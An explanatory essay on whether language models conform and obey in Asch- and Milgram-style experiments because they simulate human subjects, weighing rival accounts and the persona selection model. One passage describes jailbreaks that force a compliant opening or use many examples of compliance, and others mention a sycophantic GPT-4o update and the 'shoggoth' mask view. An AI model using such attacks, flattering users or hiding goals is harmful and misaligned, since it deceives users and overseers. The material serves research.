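# Do language models conform and obey because they simulate human experimental subjects?

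## The human experiments and the models that repeat them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run versions of classic social psychology experiments on these models. They show a model the wrong answers of several other "participants", or write a prompt in which an "experimenter" orders it to keep hurting somebody. Models often conform or obey, sometimes at rates close to the human ones. One explanation is that the model imitates a person. Its training text is full of human behavior, including reports of these very experiments, so it may produce what a human subject would do. Other explanations don't involve imitating a person. To choose between them, we need to know what the human participants did, and those results are more mixed than the experiments' fame suggests.

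Most of the argument is based on two experiments. Solomon Asch studied conformity, which means giving in to a group of equals, and Stanley Milgram studied obedience to an authority.

### Asch's line judgments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment with groups of seven to nine male college students in a classroom. The experimenter shows them a card with one vertical line and a card with three, and each student in turn says aloud which of the three matches the first. All but one of the students are confederates, who work for the experimenter and pose as ordinary participants. The real subject sits next to last, so he hears nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the critical trials, the confederates all name the same wrong line, which is off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. In the other six they answer correctly so that they remain believable.

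The task is easy. In Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), 37 students judged the same lines with no group to contradict them and erred on 0.7% of the critical trials. The 123 students who faced a wrong majority erred on 36.8%, so most of their answers were still right.

Subjects also varied widely around the average. Of the 123, 29 (24%) never yielded, six yielded every time, and 27% yielded on eight or more of the 12 trials. If every subject had yielded independently on each trial with probability 0.368, the chance of never yielding would have been 0.632 to the twelfth power, or about 0.4%, and one would expect at most one such person in the sample. The same conformity rate can therefore come from a mixture of stubborn and pliable people, or from one source that yields at random with the same probability on every trial, and we can't distinguish the two from the rate alone.

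Asch then varied the group's size and whether it was unanimous. A single opponent had little effect, and subjects erred 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised errors to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Beyond three, the error rate changed little; it was 37.1% with seven opponents and 31.2% with fifteen. Breaking the group's unanimity had a much stronger effect. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which compares language models with Asch's subjects, cites a steeper fall from his 1951 report, from about 32% to 5.5%. Errors dropped to 9% even when the dissenter always picked a line further from the truth than the majority's choice.

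Asch's finding has held up when other laboratories repeated the experiment, though usually at a lower level. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people followed the majority on 29% of critical trials, and individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Experiments that used exactly Asch's lines and live confederates averaged 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries whose culture puts the group before the individual. "About a third" is thus correct for Asch's own students but somewhat high for people in general. Because the rate varies this much, any claim that a model conforms at the human rate needs to specify which human rate it means.

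### Evidence and disapproval

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform, and the field still uses their distinction. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's answers as evidence about the truth, like a traveler who follows the crowd because it is probably heading for the exit. Under normative influence, a person conforms to avoid the others' disapproval, and may do so while privately certain that they are wrong.

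Asch found both types of motive when he interviewed his subjects. Some of those who yielded most had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried desperately to hide it. A few yielded in order "not to spoil your results", a courtesy to the experimenter that fits neither type well.

Bond and Smith hold that normative influence is the main cause of conformity in Asch's task, since the lines leave so little room for doubt. Their own data give this only limited support. If fear of disapproval were the main cause, subjects should yield less when the majority cannot find out their answers. The meta-analysis found no significant difference, though only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers in this way. In the American studies, subjects yielded more when the wrong line was closer in length to the right one. That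 looks more like informational influence, because a harder judgment gives people a better reason to rely on others, but the effect was no longer significant when studies from other countries were included.

The distinction matters in practice for language models. A model being tested has no classmates to face afterwards, so it lacks the usual reasons for normative influence, though it may have learned from its training text about people who have them. Other participants' answers in its prompt can still be informative.

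### Milgram's shock generator

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man drew lots with an actor posing as another volunteer to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the actor was always the learner. The experimenter strapped the actor into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and seated the participant in front of a shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each participant had felt a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

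The teacher read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock and then move one switch higher. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to each correct one. In this version he made no sound until 300 volts, the twentieth switch, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again after 315 volts, and the teacher heard nothing from him after that.

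If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order: "Please continue" or "Please go on"; "The experiment requires that you continue"; "It is absolutely essential that you continue"; and "You have no other choice, you must go on." He started again from the first prod each time the teacher showed new reluctance. If a man still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended, and Milgram recorded the highest switch the man had pressed.

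Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, four at 315, two at 330, and one each at 345, 360 and 375. The other 26, or 65%, went on to 450 volts. Milgram had asked Yale students to predict the result, and they expected far fewer to go that far. Few of the men were calm. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter.

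Milgram's 65% figure comes from one version of his experiment. His 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, describes 18 variants. According to Scientific American, almost everyone went to 450 volts in a pilot study in which the learner gave no sign of distress. When teacher and learner sat in the same room, 40% did, and fewer still when the teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate. The well-known version in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts also differs from the 1963 experiment. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reports that 25 of 40 participants in that version went to 450 volts. A language model prompt that combines the wall-pounding of one version with the spoken protests of another has no exact human counterpart.

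According to Milgram, nearly all of these men believed the shocks were real. He had asked them afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, and the average answer was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14, "extremely painful". But he worded the question as if the shocks were real, which gave a man with doubts little chance to voice them. Historians who have worked through Milgram's archive dispute his claim. Gina Perry, the best known of them, argues that many participants suspected a trick and that those who did were more willing to continue. If she is right, some of the 26 were playing along with what they thought was an act, and the 65% overstates how many people will knowingly hurt a stranger when ordered to.

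Newer experiments avoid some of these problems but have others. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, ordered participants to send real, mildly painful shocks, so the experiment did not rely on them believing that fake shocks were real. Other teams stop early to protect participants. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports on a Polish study by Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues, who tested 80 volunteers and ended the session at the tenth switch. Under a male professor, 90% got that far, compared with 88% under a female professor. All 40 of Milgram's participants went past the tenth switch, so these figures do not show more obedience than he found.

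### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Researchers also repeatedly test models for three biases in judgment. Anchoring occurs when a number that someone has just encountered pulls their estimate towards it. For example, people first asked whether a river is longer than 500 miles guess a shorter length than people asked about 5,000. Framing occurs when wording alone changes a choice, as when patients accept an operation if told it has a 90% survival rate but decline it if told it has a 10% death rate. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

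### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next one. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

p(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user or developer chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. This drawing is called sampling.

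The temperature matters for any comparison with human percentages. If a model at a temperature of 1 gives the correct line in an Asch question a probability of 0.7 and the majority's wrong line 0.3, it conforms in 30% of many runs, much as a group of people might. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model with the same prompt conforms about 16% of the time, and the rate falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero. Experimenters can also ask many different questions once each and count the share on which the model yields, but that is a different measure from the rate over repeated runs of one question.

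The scores come from training in two stages. In pre-training, developers adjust billions of numerical parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in an enormous collection of text, much of it from books and the web. Accounts of the Asch and Milgram experiments are common there. A psychology textbook from Macmillan includes Milgram's 26 of 40 in a table. Even *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a set of Cambridge course notes for mathematicians, has a section on each experiment. The retellings are not always accurate. FORRT's *Conformity*, an open teaching text, describes Asch's confederates as students at Swarthmore College, where he taught, but Asch wrote that he drew each majority from the same student body as its subject and that no subject came from Swarthmore. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the mistakes in its text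 as well as the facts.

After pre-training, a language model will continue almost any document, including the transcript of an obedience experiment. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and then reinforcing the kinds of reply that human raters or automatic graders score highly. They reward it both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. These aims conflict when someone orders the model to give another person a 450-volt shock.

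The text that a finished assistant continues usually opens with a system prompt, in which the developer or experimenter sets out the model's role and rules. The conversation follows, including the model's own earlier replies. A psychology experiment on a model has to fit into this text, so a list of answers replaces the confederates, and Milgram's prods become further messages.

Soffer and colleagues adapted Asch's design to test 12 language models. They gave the models questions from nine sets, including a written version of the line task, along with the answers of seven other participants who all chose the same wrong option. They counted a model as conforming when it switched from the answer it gave on its own to the group's. When the models were told nothing about who the other participants were, they conformed in 13.3% of cases on average. One small model reached 40.8%, and none of the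 rest exceeded 16.9%. In other runs, a sentence in the system prompt assigned the model to a group, such as "Group Blue". Conformity rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group, and adding an ally from that group who answered correctly left it at 16.4%. In Asch's experiments, subjects mostly stopped yielding when one ally gave the correct answer.

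## The simulation account and five rival explanations

Soffer and colleagues measured how often models adopt a group's wrong answer, but not why they adopt it. The possible explanations often predict the same answer from a model, so each must be stated exactly before an experiment can count for or against it.

### The simulation account

According to the simulation account, a model yields to pressure because it simulates a human participant. It infers from the prompt what kind of person is in the described situation, then generates what that person would do.

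Suppose a prompt describes a laboratory at Yale, a volunteer for a memory study, and an experimenter who tells him to go on after the learner pounds on the wall. The prompt doesn't mention the volunteer's character. The model infers from similar scenes in its training text that he is a fairly ordinary man, uneasy but unwilling to walk out on a scientist. It writes that he objects, laughs nervously and presses the next switch.

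The inference about the person distinguishes this account, since a model could also respond to the situation without making one. If the account is right, changing the person in the prompt while keeping the situation the same should change the response by about as much as real people of those two kinds differ. A model that obeyed equally often whether the volunteer was described as stubborn or timid would not be simulating them, even if its obedience rate exactly matched Milgram's 65%.

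The simulation account is a claim about what the model's response depends on. It doesn't require the model to feel nervous or to contain a working copy of a human mind.

### From simulators to the persona selection model

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a model trained only to predict text as a simulator, and of the people and things in its text as simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Physics governs a student taking an exam, but a wrong answer reflects the student's knowledge, not a flaw in physics. In the same way, a wrong answer in generated text can belong to a character, and another prompt might have produced a character who knew the right one. Since pre-training also rewards predicting people's mistakes, a model that picks the wrong line in Asch's task may still be able to compare lengths.

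Janus was writing about models that had only been pre-trained and left open how reinforcement learning changes them. Readers also disagreed about the word "simulator". Some objected that predicting a person's words is a different task from imitating the person, and can be harder. Others replied that the word describes only how text unfolds token by token, not what goes on inside the network. If they are right, janus's picture is not enough to support the simulation account of conformity, which also requires the model to infer a kind of person.

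*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to someone playing a role. The comparison lets people use ordinary words such as "belief" and "goal" for the character without claiming that the underlying system has beliefs. A chatbot is closer to an improviser than to an actor who knows his part before he starts, because at any point in a conversation many characters fit what has been said so far. The model maintains a probability distribution over these characters, which the paper calls a superposition, and each sampled token narrows it. Shanahan's summary of his work, *Large Language Models*, adds that a model can play many roles at once.

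If a model can settle on a different character in each run, a hundred runs of one prompt may resemble a hundred subjects more than one subject tested a hundred times. We can't tell from the role-play picture alone how probable each character is, or how much a few sentences about a laboratory change those probabilities.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit janus and Shanahan among their predecessors. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. Marks and colleagues call all these characters "personas", but in psychology experiments on models, a persona is usually a description in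 the prompt, such as a name or a personality trait, so "character" is clearer for what the model simulates.

The formal version in *The persona selection model* treats post-training as updating on evidence. After pre-training, the model assigns some probability to many possible Assistants, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each training example raises the probability of the Assistants that would have given the reply in that example and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, so chance and the prompt continue to affect which one appears in a conversation.

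Some of the evidence comes from assistants that talk as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a small vending operation, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the human characters that the Assistant draws on. If they are right, the Assistant might also have picked up the human tendency to go along with majorities, without anyone asking it to play an experimental subject.

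Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does, that the Assistant is the same in every context, or that the model always stays in character. They also allow that models learn new abilities in post-training and that the simulation can be poor. Allowing for poor simulation makes the theory hard to refute. They attribute some unhuman mistakes, such as the statement that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the underlying model's limited abilities rather than to a failure of the theory. Anyone who explains conformity by simulation can similarly count a humanlike rate of conformity as support and attribute an unhumanlike rate to poor simulation. To avoid this, they have to specify in advance which departures from human behavior would count against their explanation.

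### The mixture formula

If a model has a distribution over characters, its response rate is an average over them:

P(*r* | *c*) = Σₖ P(*k* | *c*) · P(*r* | *k*, *c*)

Here *c* is the context, *r* is a response and *k* runs over the possible characters. P(*k* | *c*) is the probability of character *k* given the context, and P(*r* | *k*, *c*) is the probability that this character gives the response in that context. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous version that integrates over a speaker's possible states, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

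Take an Asch question and just two characters, a typical participant and a helpful assistant. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the participant gives the group's wrong answer 35% of the time and the assistant 5% of the time. If the prompt makes the participant 40% likely and the assistant 60% likely, the model conforms at a rate of

0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.17

If a few added lines about a 1950s classroom and a row of students raise the probability of the participant to 90%, the rate becomes 0.90 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.32. Conformity nearly doubles, although neither character has become more conformist. But a model that is always the assistant, and whose assistant yields 17% of the time, would have produced the same first result.

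The formula can also be extended to repeated trials in which the model's earlier answers stay in the transcript. If the model conforms on the first trial, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the character is the participant rises from 40% to 0.14 / 0.17, or about 82%, and the chance of conforming on the next trial rises from 17% to about 30%. If the model resists on the first trial, the chance of conforming on the next falls to about 14%. Over many trials, the model would conform often in some runs and rarely in others, similar to the variation among Asch's subjects. Earlier answers have no such effect if the experimenter starts a new conversation for every question.

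The formula holds mathematically for any model, because anyone can split a response rate into parts and call the parts characters. It makes an empirical claim only if the characters stay consistent across situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona in this way. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values persist, so persona and situation together predict what the person does. By this standard, a "typical participant" invented to explain a model's answers about lines should also predict what the model does in Milgram's shock experiment.

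Kang and colleagues use the formula to argue that post-training damages simulation. Developers want an assistant to have one consistent voice, so post-training makes the speaker's personality, which is one part of its state, largely independent of the context. In the example, the probability that the speaker is the assistant would stay close to 1 whatever the prompt described, and conformity would stay near 5%. To test the general claim, they compared seven models before and after post-training on five collections of conversations. The pre-trained models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained models predicted human replies much less well. However, the conversations came from sources such as Reddit, chatbot logs and booking tasks, and didn't involve a unanimous group or an insistent experimenter.

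Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, put more emphasis on what remains after post-training. They hold that post-training makes the helpful Assistant the default but doesn't erase the other characters, which explicit prompts can still bring out. The two positions differ mostly in degree. If either is correct, an experiment that relies on a vague scene to get the model to simulate a human subject should work better on a model that has only been pre-trained than on one post-trained as an assistant.

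### Five other routes to the same answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model which of three lines, 5, 8 and 10 centimeters long, matches an 8-centimeter line. The prompt includes the answers of seven other participants, who all chose 10, and the model also answers 10. On the simulation account, the model is simulating a student who doesn't want to stand out. Five other accounts also explain this answer.

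**Recall.** According to the recall account, the model recognizes an experiment and reproduces its published result. It has read that people in Asch's experiment go along with the group, so it does the same. But Asch's result was a rate of 36.8% across many people and trials, and a single answer can't reproduce a rate. A model that had learned only that people conform would give the group's answer nearly every time. Recall can therefore lead a model to conform more than Asch's subjects did, or to match them.

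Simulation also depends on what the model has read about people. But recall only works if someone has published the experiment, while a simulator could work out how a person would behave in a situation that nobody has studied. Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a model can lose particular text and keep a way of behaving. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, unlearn impoliteness, using impolite replies that it had written earlier. With one method, the share of a reply, measured back from its end, that the model could still predict correctly fell from 21.9% to 4.2%. But its score for giving up impoliteness rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. This was one trait in one model, and the lost text wasn't a published experiment, so the result shows only that a model can forget much of the wording and still largely keep the behavior.

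**Instruction.** On the instruction account, the model treats the prompt, including the name of the experiment or a persona sentence, as a request for a certain behavior. If the prompt above opened with "You are a participant in Asch's conformity experiment", an assistant trained to give people what they ask for might take that as a request to conform. Kang and colleagues note that post-trained models are more sensitive to words they interpret as instructions, even implicit ones.

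Instruction and simulation are particularly hard to separate when the prompt includes a persona. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, split a model's behavior into selecting a character state and then acting it out. In their formula, a persona description influences the response only through the selected state. The simulation account needs something like this, since "You are shy" should lead the model to simulate a shy person, who then conforms. On the instruction account, the word "shy" raises conformity directly. The formula can't show which account is right, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the description has no direct effect rather than testing it. They also define the state so broadly, as the goals, principles and tendencies active in the current task, that it could include having been asked to conform.

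**Information.** According to the information account, the model treats other people's answers as evidence about the right answer. If seven people disagree with it about the lengths, it may have misread them. This is what Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence. It involves no fear of disapproval, and seven agreeing measuring instruments would have the same effect as seven people. Yielding can then be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues include this in their description of a responsible professional, who keeps a well-supported position under pressure and changes it when stronger evidence appears. That rule is hard to apply to seven answers given without reasons, because they provide some evidence but no argument.

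**Disposition.** On the disposition account, the trained assistant has its own tendency to yield, whether or not it represents a human participant. If human raters prefer agreeable replies, post-training strengthens agreement, and the assistant then agrees with a mistaken user as readily as with seven mistaken strangers. Li and colleagues cite an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. Dispositions can also work against yielding, since training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it a tendency to disobey Milgram's experimenter.

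**Continuation.** On this account, the model keeps complying because it extends the pattern of earlier turns in the transcript. The group is right in six of Asch's 18 rounds, and a model that agrees in those rounds builds up a record of giving the group's answer, which it extends when the group answers 10. Milgram's procedure sets a stronger pattern, because the transcript already contains 19 shocks when the learner first pounds on the wall, at the twentieth switch.

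Marks and colleagues describe the same effect in attacks on chatbots. If an attacker makes a reply begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model usually goes on to help, even with a request it would otherwise refuse. They think this happens because the opening shows the model an Assistant who complies, and they say prompts containing many examples of compliance work for the same reason. Similarly, in the calculation with two characters, one conforming answer raised the chance of another from 17% to 30%. So we can't tell from persistence alone whether a model is extending a pattern or inferring a character. If it has inferred a compliant character, it should also give in to new kinds of demands, whereas a mere pattern should weaken when the format of the conversation changes.

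### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different effects for four changes to an experiment. The experimenter can name the experiment in the prompt, replace the textbook content with invented content of the same structure, add a persona, or ask the model to describe what somebody else does instead of taking part. The predictions below follow from the definitions and assume everything else stays the same.

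| Account | Prompt names the experiment | Content is invented | Prompt adds a persona | Model describes someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behavior of a person who knows the trick | Yielding continues, as it would in people | Changes match the differences between real people | About as much yielding as when the model takes part |
| Recall | Closer match with the published result | Little or no yielding | No change, unless a published result covers that group | The published result again |
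| Instruction | More yielding, if the name suggests it | No change if the suggestive wording stays | Changes follow the wording, possibly too far | Whatever the request seems to want from that person |
| Information | Less yielding, if the name reveals that the answers are staged | More yielding where the model is less sure of its own answer | No change, unless it affects who is likely to be right | Yielding where the answers would persuade that person |
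| Disposition | Little change | Little change | Little change | The person may yield more or less than the model does |
| Continuation | Little change | No change if the earlier turns are still compliant | Little change after several compliant turns | The person goes on as in the earlier turns |

Under the simulation account, naming an experiment in the prompt can change the kind of person the model simulates. Milgram's volunteers thought they were in a study of memory, but a prompt that names his obedience experiment describes someone who has reason to think the shocks are fake. If Perry is right about the original participants, such a person might be more willing to continue. In Asch's task, someone who knows that the others are confederates has less reason to go along with them. If naming Asch's experiment increases yielding, that therefore favors recall or instruction over simulation,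 while an increase in obedience when the prompt names Milgram's is ambiguous.

Invented content is the clearest test of recall, as long as it is unfamiliar enough that the model doesn't recognize a disguised version of the old experiment. It is less useful for separating simulation from information, because people also rely more on others when a question is unfamiliar. Personas can separate simulation from disposition, but only where psychologists know how real groups differ, because a good simulator should show no difference between groups that obey equally often.

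Describing someone else is a different task from acting, and a model might do one well and the other badly. Li and colleagues similarly define a model as having unlearned a persona if instructions no longer make it behave like such a person, even if it can still explain what that person is like. An accurate description of how a subject would conform is therefore weak evidence that the model simulates a subject when it conforms.

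Several of the accounts can also be true together. A model might recognize Asch's experiment in some runs and treat the other participants' answers as evidence in different runs. Or a request might make the model select a character, and later turns might then reinforce that character's behavior.

### When the assistant is itself a character

The persona selection model complicates this scheme. If the Assistant is a character that the model simulates, then any tendency of the Assistant to yield is both a disposition and a product of simulation, so the two accounts are not mutually exclusive.

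The two accounts still differ over whose behavior the model produces. In the simulation account, it is the behavior of a human participant, such as a student in Asch's classroom or a volunteer at Yale. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant would do. The Assistant may know that it is an AI, have read about Milgram and object to hurting people. If it gives in anyway, the tendency is the Assistant's own, even if it inherited that tendency from human text. A simulated subject is the likelier explanation if the model's yielding rate varies with the participants described in the prompt as it does among real people, whereas a rate that stays the same for very different participants points to the Assistant.

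Minder and colleagues tested whether an assistant's values can come from a character in its pre-training data. They inserted short first-person reflections expressing a chosen set of values into about 10% of the pre-training documents for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Post-training then linked the character in these reflections to the assistant. The finished models made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The benefit was smaller when the post-training examples didn't match the character. The models were small and the researchers built the character on purpose, but the experiment shows that an assistant's apparent disposition can come from a simulated character.

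It is less clear whether anything besides characters drives an assistant's behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. In the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters it runs. The opposite extreme is the "shoggoth", named after an alien monster, which has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these is a router, which has no elaborate goals but has learned which character to bring out to get a certain result. They also consider an actor, a humanlike character who plays the Assistant and may distort the part.

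Another of their possibilities, that the model simulates a whole story, is especially relevant to Milgram's experiment. A story can develop in a way that none of its characters intend. A model continuing a Milgram transcript might then have the teacher press the last switch because accounts of the experiment tend to end that way, not because it has inferred anything about the teacher. The output would read like a simulated participant's, although the model would be doing something much closer to recalling those accounts.

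A model may keep some of the Assistant's traits even when it is writing as someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a task it prefers, and tails a harmful one that it dislikes. Asked to complete the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The results were similar across 50 versions of the test, while the pre-trained model that Sonnet 4.5 was built from typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. One explanation, "persona leakage", is that post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, including the words of other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which view is right. But if there is leakage, a simulated Milgram volunteer will have some of the Assistant's traits,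 and may refuse at a point where a real volunteer would have pressed the switch.

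## Milgram's obedience experiment with language models

A prompt can ask a language model either to narrate Milgram's experiment, writing about a named volunteer who gives the shocks, or to participate as the teacher, deciding at each step whether to press the next switch. Researchers started with narration, on a model that is now several generations old, and later moved to participation. How often models went to the last switch ranges from never to almost always.

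### A hundred volunteers on paper

The narrated version comes from Aher, Arriaga and Kalai's *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023, first released in 2022). Their program used a language model to produce records of a whole sample of participants, which they compared with Milgram's 1963 results. The model was text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, at a temperature of 1.

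The program created 100 simulated subjects by combining the titles Mr. and Ms. with the ten most common surnames in each of five racial groups in the US census. Half of the subjects were therefore women, although all of Milgram's were men. The starting text was the same for every subject except for the name and matching pronouns.

That text is a page long and reads as a record of what a subject, such as Mr. Lopez, did in a study of memory and learning. It doesn't mention Milgram, but it follows his 1963 procedure closely and even keeps Yale and the five-dollar payment. It ends with a practice round, also written in advance, in which Mr. Lopez twice punishes a wrong answer. Both times he "shocks the learner with a slight shock" of a stated voltage and moves on to the next question.

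The program then went through the shock levels one at a time. At each level it added a few lines giving the voltage and what the learner did, followed by the words "Mr. Lopez", and kept only the first sentence of the model's continuation. It then used the same model to classify the behavior in this sentence. It showed the model the sentence twice, each time with an unfinished note by the experimenter, first on whether Mr. Lopez had stopped the experiment and then on whether he had shocked the learner. The program took the more probable ending of each note as the answer. If Mr. Lopez had stopped the experiment, the run was over. If he had only failed to give the shock, the program added the first of Milgram's four prods and the model wrote another sentence. This continued with the next prods until he either gave in or refused the fourth. At each new level the prods began again from the first.

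After a pilot run, Aher and colleagues added the note about stopping. In the pilot, the model kept writing that the subject had ended the experiment, but the program continued with its script. Later sentences explained the contradiction, for example with a statement that the experiment had restarted.

They print most of Mr. Lopez's record. Up to 300 volts, he answers every mistake with the sentence from the practice round, changing only the voltage and its label. When the learner pounds on the wall, the sentence changes, and Mr. Lopez now shocks him "every 15 seconds". He becomes uncomfortable, sweats and shakes, panics, and runs out of the room after the shock at 405 volts, and the prods don't bring him back. The record also mentions the learner's screams, although in the script he makes no audible noise at that stage. The model may have taken the screams from accounts of Milgram's other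 variants, or from the common expectation that a man who receives strong shocks would scream.

### 75 of 100 against 26 of 40

Of the 100 simulated subjects, 75 went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 men, or 65%. A gap of 10 percentage points looks small, but the samples are small as well. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error that chance produces, is

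√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 points. The usual 95% interval for the true difference therefore runs from about −7 to 27 points. By the same calculation, any total between about 48 and 81 out of 100 would have been statistically indistinguishable from Milgram's result. A model whose subjects rebelled half the time would have passed, and so would one whose subjects obeyed four times out of five. More runs would help very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from Milgram's side. Even with an unlimited number of simulated subjects, the standard error would be 7.5 points.

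The simulated subjects seem to have been more uniform than Milgram's in when they stopped. Of the 25 who broke off, 23 did so after the 300-volt shock, when the learner had started to pound on the wall or had gone silent. None of Milgram's men stopped earlier. Eighteen of the 25 simulated subjects stopped at the first pounding, compared with five of the 14 men who defied Milgram, a difference of a little over two standard errors.

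The prompt may explain this. Its instructions cover right and wrong answers, but not a learner who doesn't answer at all. So at the first pounding, the practice sentence doesn't fit for the first time, and Mr. Lopez doesn't know what the procedure requires. An entirely obedient subject would have reason to pause there and ask. Some of the "stops" look like such pauses. In five of the 25, the last sentence has the subject calling for the experimenter, checking with him, looking at him, or reporting the pounding. In two more, the experimenter stops the subject from giving the shock. Milgram's experimenter would have answered a hesitant question with "Please continue". If all seven subjects had then gone on to the end, the total would have been 82, about two standard errors above the human rate.

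So the match is loose, and it excludes hardly any of the six accounts. On the recall account, a model that had read about Milgram could have learned both that most people go to the end and that disobedience starts at 300 volts. On the continuation account, a model that repeats the practice sentence until something interrupts it would produce the same pattern. A model that simulates an uneasy volunteer would too. Aher and colleagues find the disobedience more surprising than the obedience, because it breaks instructions that are explicit in the text. This is evidence against a crude version of the instruction account, in which the subject follows every instruction in the text. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model recognizes a story about obedience and adds some rebellion because such a story calls for it.

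The study barely tests the remaining two accounts. The experimenter's assurance that the shocks do no permanent damage is a kind of information, but the program never varied it. What Mr. Lopez does in a record may differ from what an assistant would do if it had to press the switch, so the study doesn't test the disposition account.

### Submerging a driver

Because their model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, Aher and colleagues also wrote a scenario of their own. In it, a corporate laboratory pays two volunteers a hundred dollars each to take part in a study of sleepiness and driving. A coin flip makes one the speaker and the other, Ms. Johnson, the driver. The experimenter straps her into a driving simulator inside a chamber and injects her with a drug that mimics severe lack of sleep. The speaker has to read to her over a microphone to keep her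 awake, and press a button that briefly submerges the chamber in water whenever she drives dangerously. The experimenter describes the suffocation as unpleasant but harmless in the long run. After 20 submersions, Ms. Johnson pulls over and honks her horn repeatedly, and after two more she makes no sound.

Again 75 of 100 simulated subjects continued to the end. Three stopped before pressing the button and one after 13 submersions. Twelve stopped when the honking started, seven when the driver fell silent, and two shortly afterwards. The exact match with the earlier total is partly luck, since the standard error of the difference between two such runs is about 6 points. No one has run this scenario with people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 75%.

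Nobody had published a result for submerged drivers that the model could have repeated. If it had only learned that people give shocks in a laboratory at Yale, it should have obeyed rarely or never here. The result rules out that narrow form of the recall account but not a broader one, because the new scenario has the same plot as Milgram's. The roles are assigned by chance, the victim can't get out, and the experimenter sits beside the subject, plays down the danger, and uses four prods, the last of which repeats Milgram's word for word. The program also uses the same order of right and wrong responses, and the victim protests after the 20th punishment and is silent after the 22nd. Aher and colleagues admit that the two experiments are similar at their core and consider this unavoidable if they want to study the same behavior.

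Milgram's shocks grow stronger at every step, while the submersions are all alike, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. Psychologists often explain human obedience in this experiment by the gradual increase, because someone who has just given 285 volts has no obvious reason to balk at 300. The model's total stayed the same without the escalation. We can't call this an error without human data, but it suggests that escalation contributed little to the model's obedience. A repeated pattern would be just as strong without it.

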